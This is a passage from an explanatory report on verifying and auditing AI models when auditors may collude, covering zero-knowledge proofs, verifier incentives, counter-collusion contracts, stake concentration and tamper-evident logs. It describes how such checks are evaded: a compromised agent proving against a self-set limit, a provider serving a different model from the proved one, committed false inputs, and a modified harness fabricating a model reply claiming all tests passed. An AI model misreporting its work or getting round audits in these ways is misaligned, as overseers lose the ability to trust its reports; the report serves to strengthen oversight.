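The coalition can still refuse to act. A lender with a 15-point gap can decline to make a proof, and nobody else can make one because nobody else has the witness. This includes an honest verifier who suspects discrimination from its own applicants' experience. If the lender proves something embarrassing, colluders can keep the proof out of the shared store or pass the lender anyway.

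Someone therefore has to decide in advance how to treat a missing proof. Gopalakrishna's system, a gateway between AI agents, blocks any regulated action that arrives without a valid proof. A regulator could similarly treat the lender as having failed if it publishes no proof by the deadline.

### A proof as a last resort

VeriLLM, the protocol for checking language models run on strangers' computers, uses a zero-knowledge proof only if the ordinary checks stop working. A verifier can then send a smart contract a proof that the computation was wrong. The contract checks the proof, penalises the provider and rewards the verifier.

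The January 2026 version keeps this proposal. Wang and colleagues write that a single honest verifier can prove that part of the provider's work breaks the model's rules, and that the contract will accept the proof whatever a coalition has reported. But their voting rules mention the proof only for indeterminate results, in which most verifiers reject the provider but too few of their numbers match. If four colluders on a committee of seven approve a false result, the vote is not indeterminate, so the rules give the three honest members no explicit way to overturn it, although the section on collusion implies that they can.

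Verifiers in VeriLLM hold the part of the model they check, so they have the witness needed to produce a proof. The computation required may be a smaller obstacle than it first appears. Wang and colleagues reject proofs for everyday use because they take orders of magnitude more work than running the model, but proofs kept as a last resort would rarely be needed. A verifier checking a finished reply makes one pass over the text, as a reward model does when it scores an answer. Times measured by Liao and colleagues suggest that a verifier with similar hardware could prove such a pass for a 7-billion-parameter model in a few minutes.

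Rounding is a harder problem. The provider's chips use floating-point numbers, while most proof systems use scaled whole numbers, so even an honest provider's results will not match the proof exactly. The contract would need a tolerance wide enough to cover this difference, and a dishonest provider could avoid detection by carefully keeping its changes to the results within that tolerance.

### When a valid proof answers the wrong question

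A valid proof can still leave the reader misinformed, because somebody chose what it would prove. In the framework of Scaramuzza and colleagues, a company's software architect and its machine-learning engineer specify the purpose of the audit, the stage it covers, the item to examine and the proof system. That makes sense for a company checking its own work, but in a contested audit it would let the audited lender choose what it is tested on.

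The meaning of an audit result can depend heavily on its wording. ZkAudit's demographic audit, for example, summarises who appears in the training data. A lender could prove that its training data are perfectly balanced between two groups and still approve one far more often than the other. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues measured the cost of this audit on photographs of flowers, so their result doesn't show how well it finds discrimination.

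The choice of test applications matters just as much. From 10,000 past applications, the lender might pick 2,000 on which the two groups do about equally well, commit to them and prove a 3-point gap. Every verifier would correctly find the proof valid. To prevent this, the lender should commit to all 10,000 applications before the 2,000 are drawn at random by a process it cannot control.

Gopalakrishna's design prevents the prover from choosing the wording of what it has to prove. A governance team signs every rule, including its version and limit, and the gateway checks that signature each time it reads the rule. Otherwise, a compromised agent could register an absurdly high limit and then validly prove that it had stayed below it. For the lender, a regulator would sign the function, the tolerance and the method for choosing applications. The coalition would then need an ally at the regulator,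 not only among the verifiers.

Proofs can also lose their connection to the case they came from. Liao and colleagues tested an ordinary proof of a model's output on two small models. It exposed changes to the output and to the proof itself, but stayed valid when they altered any of six other things:

- the request that the output answered;
- the commitment to the model;
- the numerical settings;
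- the identity of the checking program;
- the recorded order of the proof's parts;
- the occasion, by presenting an old result as a new one.

The lender could use the same weakness to present February's proof as March's, or a proof about version 3 as a proof about version 4. Liao and colleagues fix this by making the verifier check the month and version as part of the proof. On models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, their full check rejected all 13 attacks they tried and accepted the genuine result.

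### False inputs at the source

Gopalakrishna identifies a gap that better wording cannot close. A trading agent has to show that a client's order is no larger than $10 million without revealing the amount. It commits to the amount v as

C = vG + rH,

where G and H are fixed points on an elliptic curve and r is a random number that hides v. Anyone can compute a commitment to the remaining headroom, $10 million minus v, by subtracting C from 10,000,000 × G. The agent then proves that both v and the headroom lie between zero and a fixed maximum. (The real system counts in cents.) If the order exceeds the limit, the headroom is negative and the proof fails.

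An agent with an order for $12.5 million therefore cannot prove that $12.5 million is below the limit. But it can commit to $7.35 million instead and prove that this number is below the limit. The proof covers only the committed number, and nothing checks that it matches the order in the order system.

The lender could do the same with its applications by deleting refused applicants from group B, or changing their recorded group, before committing. ZkAudit does not protect against manipulated data either. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues recommend combining it with separate proofs that the data came from the right database and was prepared correctly, but someone still has to vouch for the database.

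Proofs about individual reports also leave open whether the reports are true. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe FaaS, a fairness audit in which more than 1,000 participants can post encrypted entries, each with a proof that the entry is well formed. Such a proof can show that an entry holds either "approved" or "refused", but not that the applicant exists or that the model gave that answer. A colluder can therefore invent 300 approvals and attach a valid proof to each.

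Suppose the lender signed every answer it gave to a verifier. Verifiers using Auditopus, the scheme for pooling fairness counts, could then prove that their counts matched signed answers without revealing the applications. A verifier acting alone could no longer invent answers, but a lender in the coalition would sign whatever the colluders needed. A signature from someone with no stake in the result, such as a credit bureau confirming an applicant's record, would be stronger evidence.

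Gopalakrishna suggests two ways to tie a number to its source. In the simpler one, the system that holds the original data signs the commitment. The other uses an enclave, a protected part of a computer that can certify which program it is running. The enclave's certificate contains a hash of the commitment and the request, and the proof depends on a hash of the certificate. This prevents anyone from combining a genuine certificate with somebody else's proof.

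Gopalakrishna tested this with a mock certificate authority whose secret key anyone could derive, so the tests show that the steps work together but provide no evidence of security. An enclave also certifies only which program ran. If the computer around it supplies false data, the program will still process that data. The program therefore needs an encrypted connection to the original source, and the certificate has to cover the details it uses to recognise that source. A lender that also controls the source can still put false records there.

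### A different model for customers

The lender could commit to a fair model, prove that it is fair, and use a different model for its customers. A proof that version 4 is fair does not show that version 4 made the decisions in March. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which cars ran differently during official tests.

To establish that, the lender would have to prove individual decisions. It could commit to each decision at the time, and a random draw could later select some for proof. If version 4 would have decided 5% of the cases differently, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those cases. If the coalition chooses the sample, it can leave them out. The sample also has to come from decisions that applicants received, so it should be possible to check the committed list against their letters.

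Because of rounding, even an honest lender may use a slightly different model from the one in its proof. Liao and colleagues compared the proved and ordinary versions of their reward models on 200 pairs of answers in each of 12 settings. The two versions scored the same answer higher in 93.5% to 99% of cases, with the lowest agreement on long texts. A dishonest lender could therefore use another model and, if its decisions differed from the proved model's in 6% of cases, blame rounding. Using the rounded version for customers too would remove that excuse.

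Zero-knowledge proofs can leave a smaller gap at the input. The proofs of Liao and colleagues start after the software has turned the text into numbers, so a provider could process a different text from the one in the request and still produce a valid proof of the later steps.

### Proofs that only some people can check

Everything so far assumes that anyone can check the proof. Some proof systems give up this property to save work. In a designated-verifier proof, the verifier needs a secret to check it, and anyone who knows the secret can forge a proof.

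One common approach attaches a tag to each of the prover's secret numbers. The verifier has two secret numbers, k and Δ. For a secret number x, the prover receives the tag

m = k + Δx,

through a procedure that hides x from the verifier and hides k and Δ from the prover. If k is 20, Δ is 7 and the lender's gap is 15 points, the tag is 125. To claim a gap of 3 points, the lender needs the tag 41, which it cannot work out from 125 and 15. (Real systems use numbers too large to guess.) But if a colluding verifier reveals Δ, the lender only has to subtract 7 × 12 from its tag.

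An honest verifier with its own secret will still detect the lie, but it cannot convince anyone else, because it could have forged any proof it shows them. Seven designated-verifier proofs, one for each verifier, therefore give others no more evidence than seven votes, and the coalition again wins 11.8% of random draws.

Multi-verifier proofs divide the check among a group and are secure only if the number of colluders stays below a stated limit. The prover can split each secret number into shares by choosing a random curve whose value at zero is the secret and giving each verifier one other point on the curve. With seven verifiers and up to three colluders, the prover uses a cubic curve, which four points determine. The four honest verifiers' points therefore fix the curve, so the prover cannot change the secret later, and the three colluders have too few points to discover it.

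A fourth colluder breaks both protections. The coalition can then reconstruct the lender's secrets. If the lender cooperates, the coalition can also falsify them, because a cubic curve can pass through the three honest verifiers' points and any secret the coalition chooses. Some protocols require colluders to make up less than a third of the group, which means at most two out of seven, and 35% of random draws contain more than two.

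In a related approach, several parties run the model together on data that none of them can see. Priveri, described by Scaramuzza and colleagues, does this for language models under the assumption that the parties do not collude. Protecting against parties who break the protocol can also be expensive. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training a small image model with this protection could require 5 petabytes of communication and cost $450,000 in network fees.

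A "publicly verifiable" proof may be only partly checked on the blockchain. In Liao and colleagues' system, a smart contract checks a short summary proof for about 217,000 gas, but the summary covers only selected parts of the computation. The complete check happens elsewhere, and anyone can run it if they have a file that the provider exports. If the coalition withholds that file, readers see a genuine approval on the blockchain but have to trust the auditors for the rest.

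### Setup ceremonies

Many proof systems depend on public numbers that somebody has to generate from a secret. In the version of ZkAudit that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested, these numbers are disguised powers of a secret number s. Anyone who knows s can make proofs of false statements, and readers cannot distinguish these proofs from real ones.

To avoid trusting one person with s, many people create it together in a ceremony. Each participant multiplies a secret number into the disguised numbers and then destroys it. If three participants use 3, 5 and 7, then s is 105, but someone who knows only 3 and 5 cannot calculate it. The setup is therefore safe unless all the participants collude. ZkAudit relies on a ceremony that had more than 75 participants by 2024.

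The 75 names may not belong to 75 independent people, so a cautious regulator would want to take part itself. Collusion among the other participants then doesn't matter, as long as the regulator destroyed its secret and the audit uses numbers that include its contribution. If the lender's seven verifiers held a private ceremony instead, all seven would be colluders in about one draw in 7,900.

Some proof systems, such as the Groth16 system that Liao and colleagues use for their blockchain summary, need a separate ceremony for each program. Frequent small ceremonies would give a coalition more opportunities than one large ceremony that everybody shares. Other systems need no secret. ZkAudit can use one of these, though its proofs are then longer, and Wang's framework for large language models also avoids a trusted setup.

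### Faults in the proof program

A proof system can be sound on paper and fail because of a mistake in the program. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues describe how a proof handles division in whole numbers. To show that b is the result of dividing a by c, the prover supplies a remainder r and the verifier checks that

a = b·c + r, with r at least 0 and less than c.

Suppose the lender approves 450 of 1,000 applicants in group B. The program multiplies 450 by 100 and divides by 1,000, which gives 45% with no remainder. If the programmer forgot to limit the remainder, r, the lender could claim 60% and use a remainder of −15,000, since 60 × 1,000 − 15,000 is also 45,000. Proof systems represent a negative number as a very large positive one. If the rate for group A is 60%, the false figure hides the 15-point gap, and every honest verifier finds the proof valid.

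Mistakes in calculating the random number z can also let a prover cheat. Gopalakrishna warns that the hash has to cover the entire statement and its context. If the hash left out the answer in the matrix example above, the prover could learn that z was 10 and then choose the false answer (27, 13).

Adding verifiers does not protect against a fault in the verification program, because they all run the same one. A coalition that discovers the fault can exploit it undetected for years. Independent reviews of the program and a second proof from separately written software are better defences, although separate teams sometimes make the same mistakes.

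Gopalakrishna describes a fault found while building the gateway. The prover always included an enclave certificate in its calculations, but the gateway expected one only when a particular rule was in force. Without that rule, every honest proof failed. This was a failure of completeness, and it did not cause the gateway to accept any false proofs. The individual parts had passed their tests, and the fault appeared only when the whole system ran.

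### The dispute over the largest models

The lender's audit is feasible because its model can be small and its test set is limited. People disagree about whether zero-knowledge proofs can ever cover the training of the largest AI models. The answer would matter for laws and treaties that restrict training.

Sceptics argue that the cost is too high. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote Shavit's assessment that such techniques cannot efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of parameters. They also cite Baker and colleagues, who estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000 and reveal the model's design. ZkAudit does reveal the design, though it hides the weights.

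Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept these judgements for existing methods, which they say work for models of up to about 13 billion parameters. They propose proving only parts of the training run. The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and training procedure, and publish Merkle roots of intermediate results at every step. An auditor would later pick steps at random, and the developer would rerun them on ordinary chips and prove that sampled calculations agree with the published roots. The proof would use the same floating-point arithmetic as the chips, so the rounding problem would not arise.

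This would add an estimated 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run for a 405-billion-parameter model. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips give identical results each time, which slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6% to 8.2% in tests. The estimate leaves out the cost of making the proofs. It also assumes a new method for one common way of splitting a model across chips, because the existing settings for identical results cut communication speed by 64% to 89%.

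The proposal is a plan for about three years of work with 13 open problems. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their parameters for each word, as many of the largest models do. The plan may well succeed, but its figures are much weaker evidence than a working system would be.

Zero-knowledge proofs have progressed faster for running models than for training them. Wang adapted DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, so that a proof can show its output was computed correctly. The method divides the calculation into small pieces, proves each one and merges the proofs until one remains. The final proof's size and checking time don't depend on the size of the model. The prover's work still grows with the model, so even a short proof can take a very long time to produce.

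The two sides are also partly discussing different guarantees. A proof of every step would expose even a single false step. If 1% of the steps are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a problem, but they have only a 0.03% chance of finding one false step among a million.

Random checks also bring back the need for an honest auditor. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that a developer could publish consistent records of a training run that never happened. They propose a device, ideally owned by the auditor, that records the traffic between the developer's machines. A colluding auditor could supply false recordings, or tell the developer which steps it would check before the developer had committed to them. If several verifiers chose the steps together, one honest contribution would keep the choice unpredictable, but each recording would still depend on whoever controlled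 the device.

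## Stakes, counter-collusion contracts and who pays the verifier

Most of the defences so far need somebody to do the checking, and checking costs money. Suppose a verifier earns a reward R for each report and spends C on checking. A share f of the results it receives are false. If it approves a false result, there is a probability e that someone exposes the mistake, and the verifier then loses the reward and pays a penalty S. A careful verifier earns R − C. One that approves everything without looking earns R − fe(R + S) on average, so blind approval pays more whenever

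C > fe(R + S).

In a simple example, a verifier receives a reward of 10 per result, checking costs 1, and a verifier caught approving a false result loses the reward and pays a penalty of 40. If 1% of results are false and half of the false approvals are discovered, blind approval earns an average of 9.75 per result and honest checking earns 9. Planting known errors in 3% of cases, and catching every verifier that approves them, lowers the average for blind approval to about 8.3, which is less than honest checking earns.

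Good security makes this incentive, the verifier's dilemma, even stronger. *It Takes Two* (2024) explains that if penalties deter every rational cheat, no rational verifier will bother to check, and once nobody checks, the penalties no longer deter anyone.

### Random spot checks

*Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) takes the decision to check away from the verifier. A randomly chosen computer runs a model and reports the output. With a fixed probability, the protocol randomly picks one or more validators to run the same model without seeing that output. If the results match, everyone gets paid. If they differ, an arbitration process decides who was wrong and fines them.

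They compare this with a network in which a verifier chooses whether to check, and the provider cheats just often enough to make checking barely worthwhile. About 0.98% of results are false and go undetected when the reward is 1.2 times the cost of running the model, the penalty is 150 times that cost and the net gain for catching a cheat is 100 times that cost. A user who sends 50 requests a day would receive one of these results roughly every two days.

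With one validator per spot check, honesty is the best strategy for everyone if

p > C / ((1 − r)(R + S)),

where r is the share of the network that colludes with the provider. With r at 10% and the same reward and penalty, checking 0.735% of results is enough.

That low rate assumes that a successful cheat earns only the ordinary fee. If a false result is also worth an extra amount G to the provider, the same reasoning gives

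p > (C + G) / ((1 − r)(R + S + G)).

In the lender's register, 30% of validators are colluders. To deter the lender, the protocol would have to check just under 1% of results if G were zero, and 57% if G were 100 times the cost of a run. If G were above about 350 times that cost, even checking every result would not deter the lender, because 30% of checks go to a colluder. Using three validators per check raises this limit to about 5,400 times, since all three would have to be colluders for a check to fail.

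Arbitration is another weak point. In Zhang and Wang's design for AI models, all the computers on the network vote on a dispute, and a verdict needs the votes of two thirds of them. The lender's 70 honest verifiers can reach the required 67 votes only if no more than three are absent.

### Paying verifiers to agree

Some schemes avoid arbitration by comparing each verifier's report with a peer's and paying them when the reports agree. If one verifier checks honestly, the other can match its report reliably only by checking too. But two verifiers that approve everything also agree, and they avoid the cost of checking. With a reward of 10 and a checking cost of 1, two honest verifiers earn 9 each and two lazy ones earn 10 each.

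In an approach called peer prediction, economists design payments that make honest reports more attractive. One common version pays more for agreement on a rare verdict, using a logarithm of the verdict's probability. *It Takes Two* points out that this fails when cheating is very rare. The logarithmic term is 4.6 if 1% of results are false and 13.8 if one in a million is, and it grows without limit as the rate approaches zero. Nobody can estimate such small rates well, so the payments become unstable.

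*It Takes Two* sees more promise in a 2023 mechanism by Kong that does not need the rate. In simplified form, it counts how often two verifiers' verdicts coincide over a batch of audits and calculates

(both pass × both fail) − (only the first passes × only the second passes).

The payment is proportional to the product of the scores from two batches. A verifier that passes everything gets zero. If two honest verifiers find 8 sound results and 2 false ones in each batch of ten, they score 16 per batch, and the product is 16 × 16 = 256.

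Two colluders can score higher by agreeing beforehand to pass five particular results in each batch and fail the other five. They then score 25 per batch, or 625 in total, without checking anything. The mechanism assumes that each verifier applies the same strategy to every audit, and a prearranged list violates that assumption. Payments for agreement can prevent laziness when verifiers act separately, but they reward colluders for coordinating their answers.

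### Three contracts that try to break a coalition

Colluders have to trust each other. In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017) try to destroy that trust. A client gives the same task to two cloud providers and compares their answers. Hiring a third would allow a majority vote, but could cost more than doing the work in-house. With only two providers, the client will accept a false answer if both send it.

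The Prisoner's contract requires a deposit from each provider. If the answers differ, a trusted third party recomputes the task. The liar's deposit then goes to the honest provider as a bonus, minus the third party's fee. This makes betraying a partner pay better than colluding with it, provided the deposit exceeds the cost of the task plus the fee.

The providers can restore trust in each other with their own contract, which Dong and colleagues call the Colluder's contract. Each provider locks up a second deposit, which it forfeits to the other if it breaks the agreement, and the ringleader adds a bribe. Newcastle University's *Smart Counter-Collusion Contracts for Verifiable Cloud Computing (2/2)* describes the danger of an endless loop in which the colluders respond to every contract from the client with another of their own.

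The Traitor's contract counters collusion by letting one provider secretly report it to the client. The informer still submits the agreed wrong answer, so it keeps its deposit in the Colluder's contract, but it separately gives the client the correct answer. The client then calls in the third party, refunds the informer's fine and pays it a reward. Only the first provider to report is eligible for the refund and reward.

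The table applies their formulas to one set of amounts. The client pays 10 for a task that costs 6 to compute, the third party charges 25, and the client's deposit is 40. The colluders' own deposit is 60 and the bribe is 2.

| Contracts in force | What the providers do | Ringleader | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's | Both honest | 4 | 4 |
| Prisoner's | Both send the same lie | 10 | 10 |
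| Prisoner's | Ringleader lies, partner is honest | −40 | 19 |
| Prisoner's and Colluder's | Both send the same lie | 8 | 12 |
| Prisoner's and Colluder's | Ringleader lies, partner is honest | 20 | −41 |
| Prisoner's and Colluder's | Ringleader is honest, partner lies | −43 | 22 |
| All three | Both lie, partner reports it | −42 | 21 |

Under the Prisoner's contract alone, a provider that expects its partner to lie earns 19 by being honest and 10 by joining in. The Colluder's contract changes those figures to −41 and 12, so it joins in. The Traitor's contract then offers it 21 for informing. A ringleader that foresees this expects to lose 42 by proposing the plot, so it doesn't propose it and earns 4 instead. A provider that invents a plot ends up with −21, because a false accuser has to cover the third party's fee.

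In 2017, each contract cost less than a dollar in transaction fees on Ethereum. But Dong and colleagues' proof assumes two separate, rational providers who play once, receive no outside money, and face a third party that can recompute the task. Collusion among the lender's verifiers could violate each of these assumptions.

Repeated dealings can sustain collusion without the Colluder's contract. In the example, a partner who betrays the other gains 9 once (19 instead of 10), but loses 6 on every later task if both providers are honest from then on. Staying loyal pays if there is at least a 60% chance of another joint task after each one. Increasing the client's deposit to 100 raises this threshold to 92%. Random committees separate individual partners, but a coalition of 30 can still punish a traitor by excluding it from future collusion.

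If two providers have the same owner, neither has a reason to betray the other. The owner earns 20 if both tell the same lie and 8 if both are honest. If one betrays the other, the owner collects 19 and loses 40. Two verifiers that belong to the same parent company, or depend on the same large client, may behave similarly.

Outside bribes can also make collusion profitable. If the lender promises each provider more than 9 for a successful lie, lying together pays better than betrayal or informing. Dong and colleagues suggest raising the deposit, which would have to exceed the bribe plus the cost of the task and the third party's fee. A bribe of 10,000 would therefore require a deposit of more than 10,031.

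The Traitor's contract may work better against large coalitions than against pairs. If each member independently has a 5% chance of informing, a plot among four verifiers stays secret 81% of the time, and a plot among all 30 colluders only 21% of the time. But the client has to be able to confirm an informer's report, which is hard if the plot concerns fairness statistics from private data.

### What counts as a correct vote in TRUST

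TRUST, the scheme for auditing written reasoning, has no third party that recomputes the answer. In Huang and colleagues' example, a correct vote earns 6 and a slashed one costs 8. A wrong vote leads to slashing with a probability between 20% and 50%, depending on the auditor's reputation. An honest human auditor who errs 30% of the time expects at least

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 × 0.5 = 3.0

per segment. A malicious auditor who always votes wrongly expects −0.5 × 8 = −4.0. Over 1,440 segments, Huang and colleagues put its chance of breaking even below 10^−27.

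The −4.0 applies only to an auditor whose reputation has already fallen to zero. An auditor with a perfect reputation expects to lose 1.6 on its first false vote. Each wrong vote reduces reputation by a tenth, so an auditor loses half its reputation only after seven wrong votes. The 20% minimum is also below the 33% required by the paper's own condition for deterring malicious auditors. The April 2026 version raises the minimum to 35% in one calculation but leaves it at 20% in another.

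A more serious problem is that TRUST defines a correct vote as one that agrees with the consensus. If a coalition controls the consensus, the payments reverse:

| Who decides the consensus | Honest auditor | Colluding auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Honest auditors | +3.0 | −4.0 |
| The coalition | −1.0 | +6.0 |

The honest auditor in the second row agrees with the false verdict only when it makes a mistake, so its expected payoff is 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 8 × 0.5. Its reputation also falls, which makes slashing more likely on later segments, while the colluders' reputations rise.

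A minority of three colluders on a committee of seven is enough to make a sound segment fail. Taken literally, the payment rule then rewards them and exposes the four honest auditors to slashing.

Huang and colleagues expect reputation to discourage adversaries who time their attacks, because it penalises inconsistent behaviour. But colluders can vote honestly whenever they don't control the committee. On the lender's register, about 5.9% of the committees a colluder joins would include the five colluders needed for a false pass. A colluder that earned 6.0 on those committees and 3.0 on the rest would average about 3.2, slightly more than an honest auditor.

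Planted errors help here because someone set the right answer before the vote, but a colluding verifier can flag every planted error and still lie about the lender.

### How large the penalties must be

A deposit deters bribery only if the total expected penalties exceed what the audited party gains. Suppose a false pass is worth G to the lender, which needs to bribe k verifiers. Let s be the probability that someone outside the coalition proves the misconduct. Each verifier then expects to lose sD, where D is its deposit, and will want at least that much as a bribe. The lender also expects to lose sL, where L is its own fine. Ignoring the small saving from skipping the check, the bribery is unprofitable if

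s(kD + L) > G.

For a false pass worth $1 million, with four bribed verifiers and a 20% chance of exposure, each verifier's deposit must exceed $1.25 million to deter collusion if the lender faces no fine. A $2 million fine for the lender reduces this to $750,000. If a captured committee makes the final decision on guilt, the chance of exposure is zero and no deposit is large enough.

Large deposits are expensive even for honest verifiers. At an interest rate of 5%, locking up $1.25 million costs each verifier $62,500 a year. Small organisations would leave the register, so the coalition would have fewer rivals to outnumber. If one deposit backs ten audits at once, each audit gets only a tenth of the protection, because a verifier that lies in all ten can lose the deposit only once.

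The bribe itself may cost the lender nothing. In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described the "P + epsilon" attack, in which a briber promises compensation only to those who vote its way and lose. Under TRUST's payments, a winning vote earns 6 and a losing one costs up to 4 on average. If the lender promises 10.1 to any auditor who votes "pass" and loses, that auditor expects at least 6.1. An auditor who votes "pass" and wins gets the usual 6. Voting "pass" therefore pays better whatever the others do, so all the auditors do it, "pass" wins, and the lender owes nothing. The attack needs a believable promise, which a smart contract can provide.

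This works because the vote alone determines who gets paid. If an independent party could check the result later and penalise everyone who voted "pass", the lender would have to compensate them for the penalty too.

### Stake on a live network

Bittensor shows how stake can accumulate when a network pays for agreement. This blockchain is divided into subnets, each with its own AI task. Participants called miners perform the task, and validators score their work. The network calculates the median of the validators' scores, weighted by stake, reduces scores too far from it, and pays validators more when their scores are close to it.

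Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed 6.7 million daily records from 121,567 wallets on all 64 active subnets, covering March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a 51% majority.

These figures overstate the concentration among validators, because most wallets belong to miners. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held a median of 66%. One person may also own several wallets, and a validator's wallet may include stake that many others have delegated to it. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company. Their data end just before a major change to Bittensor's rules.

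Stake also predicted validators' income better than performance did. The correlation between stake and reward was about 0.80 to 0.95 in most subnets, compared with about 0.5 between reward and closeness to the consensus. Closeness to the consensus is itself weak evidence of accuracy, since a validator can achieve it by weight copying. Lui and Sun mention this practice but do not measure how common it is. Their study shows that a few wallets could control many subnets, but gives no evidence that any did.

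*How Does Stake Distribution Influence Consensus?* (2023) examined ten prominent blockchains and found voting weight concentrated among few validators, as in Bittensor. It proposes weighting votes by the square root of stake. Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's stake at the 88th percentile, which in their data raised the number of wallets needed for a majority.

Square-root weighting and caps both give large holders a reason to split their stake across wallets. Under the square-root rule, 10,000 tokens carry a weight of 100 in one wallet but 1,000 when split evenly across 100 wallets. Both rules therefore need a reliable way to tell whether two wallets have the same owner, which an open network usually lacks.

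Lui and Sun found less concentration in larger and older subnets. This is mildly encouraging for an established register, but a new one for a specialised audit would probably start out concentrated.

### When the audited party no longer pays

The evidence for changing who pays the auditor is stronger, although it comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their emissions.

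The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system, which made several changes:

- The regulator's side assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent teams repeated some of the measurements, without warning the auditors which ones.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. The factories also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from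 hiring more honest firms.

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeated measurements together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. The comparison with AI audits is also limited, because a second team can measure the same chimney but cannot repeat a fairness test on applications that only one verifier holds. The teams that repeated the measurements were also independent of the auditors. If the lender's coalition supplied the second team as well, that team would confirm the false result.

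In the lender's case, a regulator could collect a fee from every company it audits, pay verifiers from the common fund and have a separate team rerun some of the recorded decisions. If the regulator only picked verifiers at random, the lender could still pay those chosen and offer or withhold future business.

Under European law, the audited party usually pays the auditor. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for their own yearly audits. The act forbids fees that depend on the result and limits how long one firm can audit the same platform, but it does not let a regulator choose the auditor. The EU AI Act generally lets a provider that needs an outside assessor choose one. It requires none for a credit-scoring model like the lender's, so the provider assesses its own compliance.

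## Results that never enter the record

Verifiers have one less reason to lie when a regulator chooses and pays them. But a coalition may not need to lie, because it can let honest verifiers do their work and then control which of their results anyone sees.

### Hiding a failure with genuine results

The simplest way to keep a result out of the record is not to disclose the audit. If a lender commissions a private audit, learns that its gap is 15 points and never mentions the audit, outsiders can't distinguish it from a lender that nobody has audited.

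A lender can also repeat the audit until it passes and publish only that result. Suppose the true gap is 8 points, and each audit samples 200 applications from each group. About 27% of audits will, by chance, estimate a gap within the 5-point tolerance. The lender then has a 79% chance of getting a pass within five attempts and a 96% chance within ten, without falsifying any measurement.

Agents also behave differently from run to run. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an agent built on the model Qwen3-32B failed one task in 3 of 8 early runs but only 1 of 16 later ones. If the true failure rate were 3 in 8, the agent would pass a one-run audit 62.5% of the time, or 86% of the time if allowed one retry.

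A coalition that runs the shared store can also drop a dissenting verifier's report, or it can narrow the scope once the results are in. Suppose half the lender's applications from each group are for car loans and half for mortgages:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car loans | 280 of 500 | 265 of 500 | 3 points |
| Mortgages | 320 of 500 | 185 of 500 | 27 points |
| All loans | 600 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 | 15 points |

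If the coalition then describes the exercise as an audit of car loans, it can publish a gap of 3 points, which is true.

A claim can be narrowed honestly. In the email case described earlier, Zhao and colleagues narrow the claim "a person approves every external email" to emails with attachments, sent in March, under one version of the policy. They set this scope before looking at any records, so nobody can choose it to suit the result.

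### Why a valid log cannot prove compliance

Zhao and colleagues prove that a log written only by the audited party can never establish that the party complied. They start from these premises:

- The audited party writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one it did not take.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party cannot alter or forge those records.
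- A sound decision rule returns "supported" only if the claim is true and "contradicted" only if it is false.

If an agent sends two emails with approval and logs both, its log is identical to the one it would produce if it also sent a third email without approval and left it out. In both cases the signatures are valid and the hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, is unbroken. A rule that reads only this log therefore has to give the same verdict in both cases on whether every email was approved. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" in the first, so a sound rule can only answer "undecidable". Giving an outsider a copy of the log's latest hash does not solve this, because that hash covers only the entries the audited party chose to write.

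The same reasoning applies to a list of audits. If the lender claims that version 4 has passed every audit and the store holds one genuine pass, version 4 may have been audited only once, or ten times with the nine failed audits withheld.

The proof is short and hard to fault, so the premises deserve more attention. The assumption that the audited party never invents an entry is unrealistic. The main conclusion holds without this assumption, but a companion result, that one recorded violation is enough to contradict a claim, depends on it. Without it, a colluder working for the lender's competitor could invent a violation.

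The independence premise is weaker. In the email case, separate teams run the agent, the gateway and the authorisation server, but all three systems belong to the same firm. If the firm's management wants to hide an email, it may be able to instruct all three teams to hide it.

The proof also applies only where a violation could leave no trace in any independent record, and this condition often fails. For example, if the lender orders a credit check on every applicant, the credit bureau has its own list of applications.

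Finally, a sound rule must never be wrong, but most auditors accept some risk of error. An auditor could pick 60 of the bureau's March enquiries at random and look for each in the lender's list. This check would very probably expose a lender that had left out 5% of its applications. This weaker conclusion still depends on the bureau's records, without which the auditor can only guess how likely the lender was to leave something out.

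### The test with 28 false records

Zhao and colleagues support the argument with an experiment from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which a hash chain over an agent's own log flagged none of 28 false records and an outside log flagged all of them. *Hearsay* examined harnesses, the software that runs an agent and records what it does, in 16 agent frameworks. It found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

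Dai and colleagues modified aider, a harness for programming tasks, so that it wrote false records while it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply. In another 14 it added a closing paragraph, which the model had never written, claiming that all the software tests had passed. Aider's hash chain was valid in all 28 runs. A ledger kept outside the harness logged the traffic between the harness and the model. Comparing this ledger with aider's records exposed all 14 omissions and 14 fabrications.

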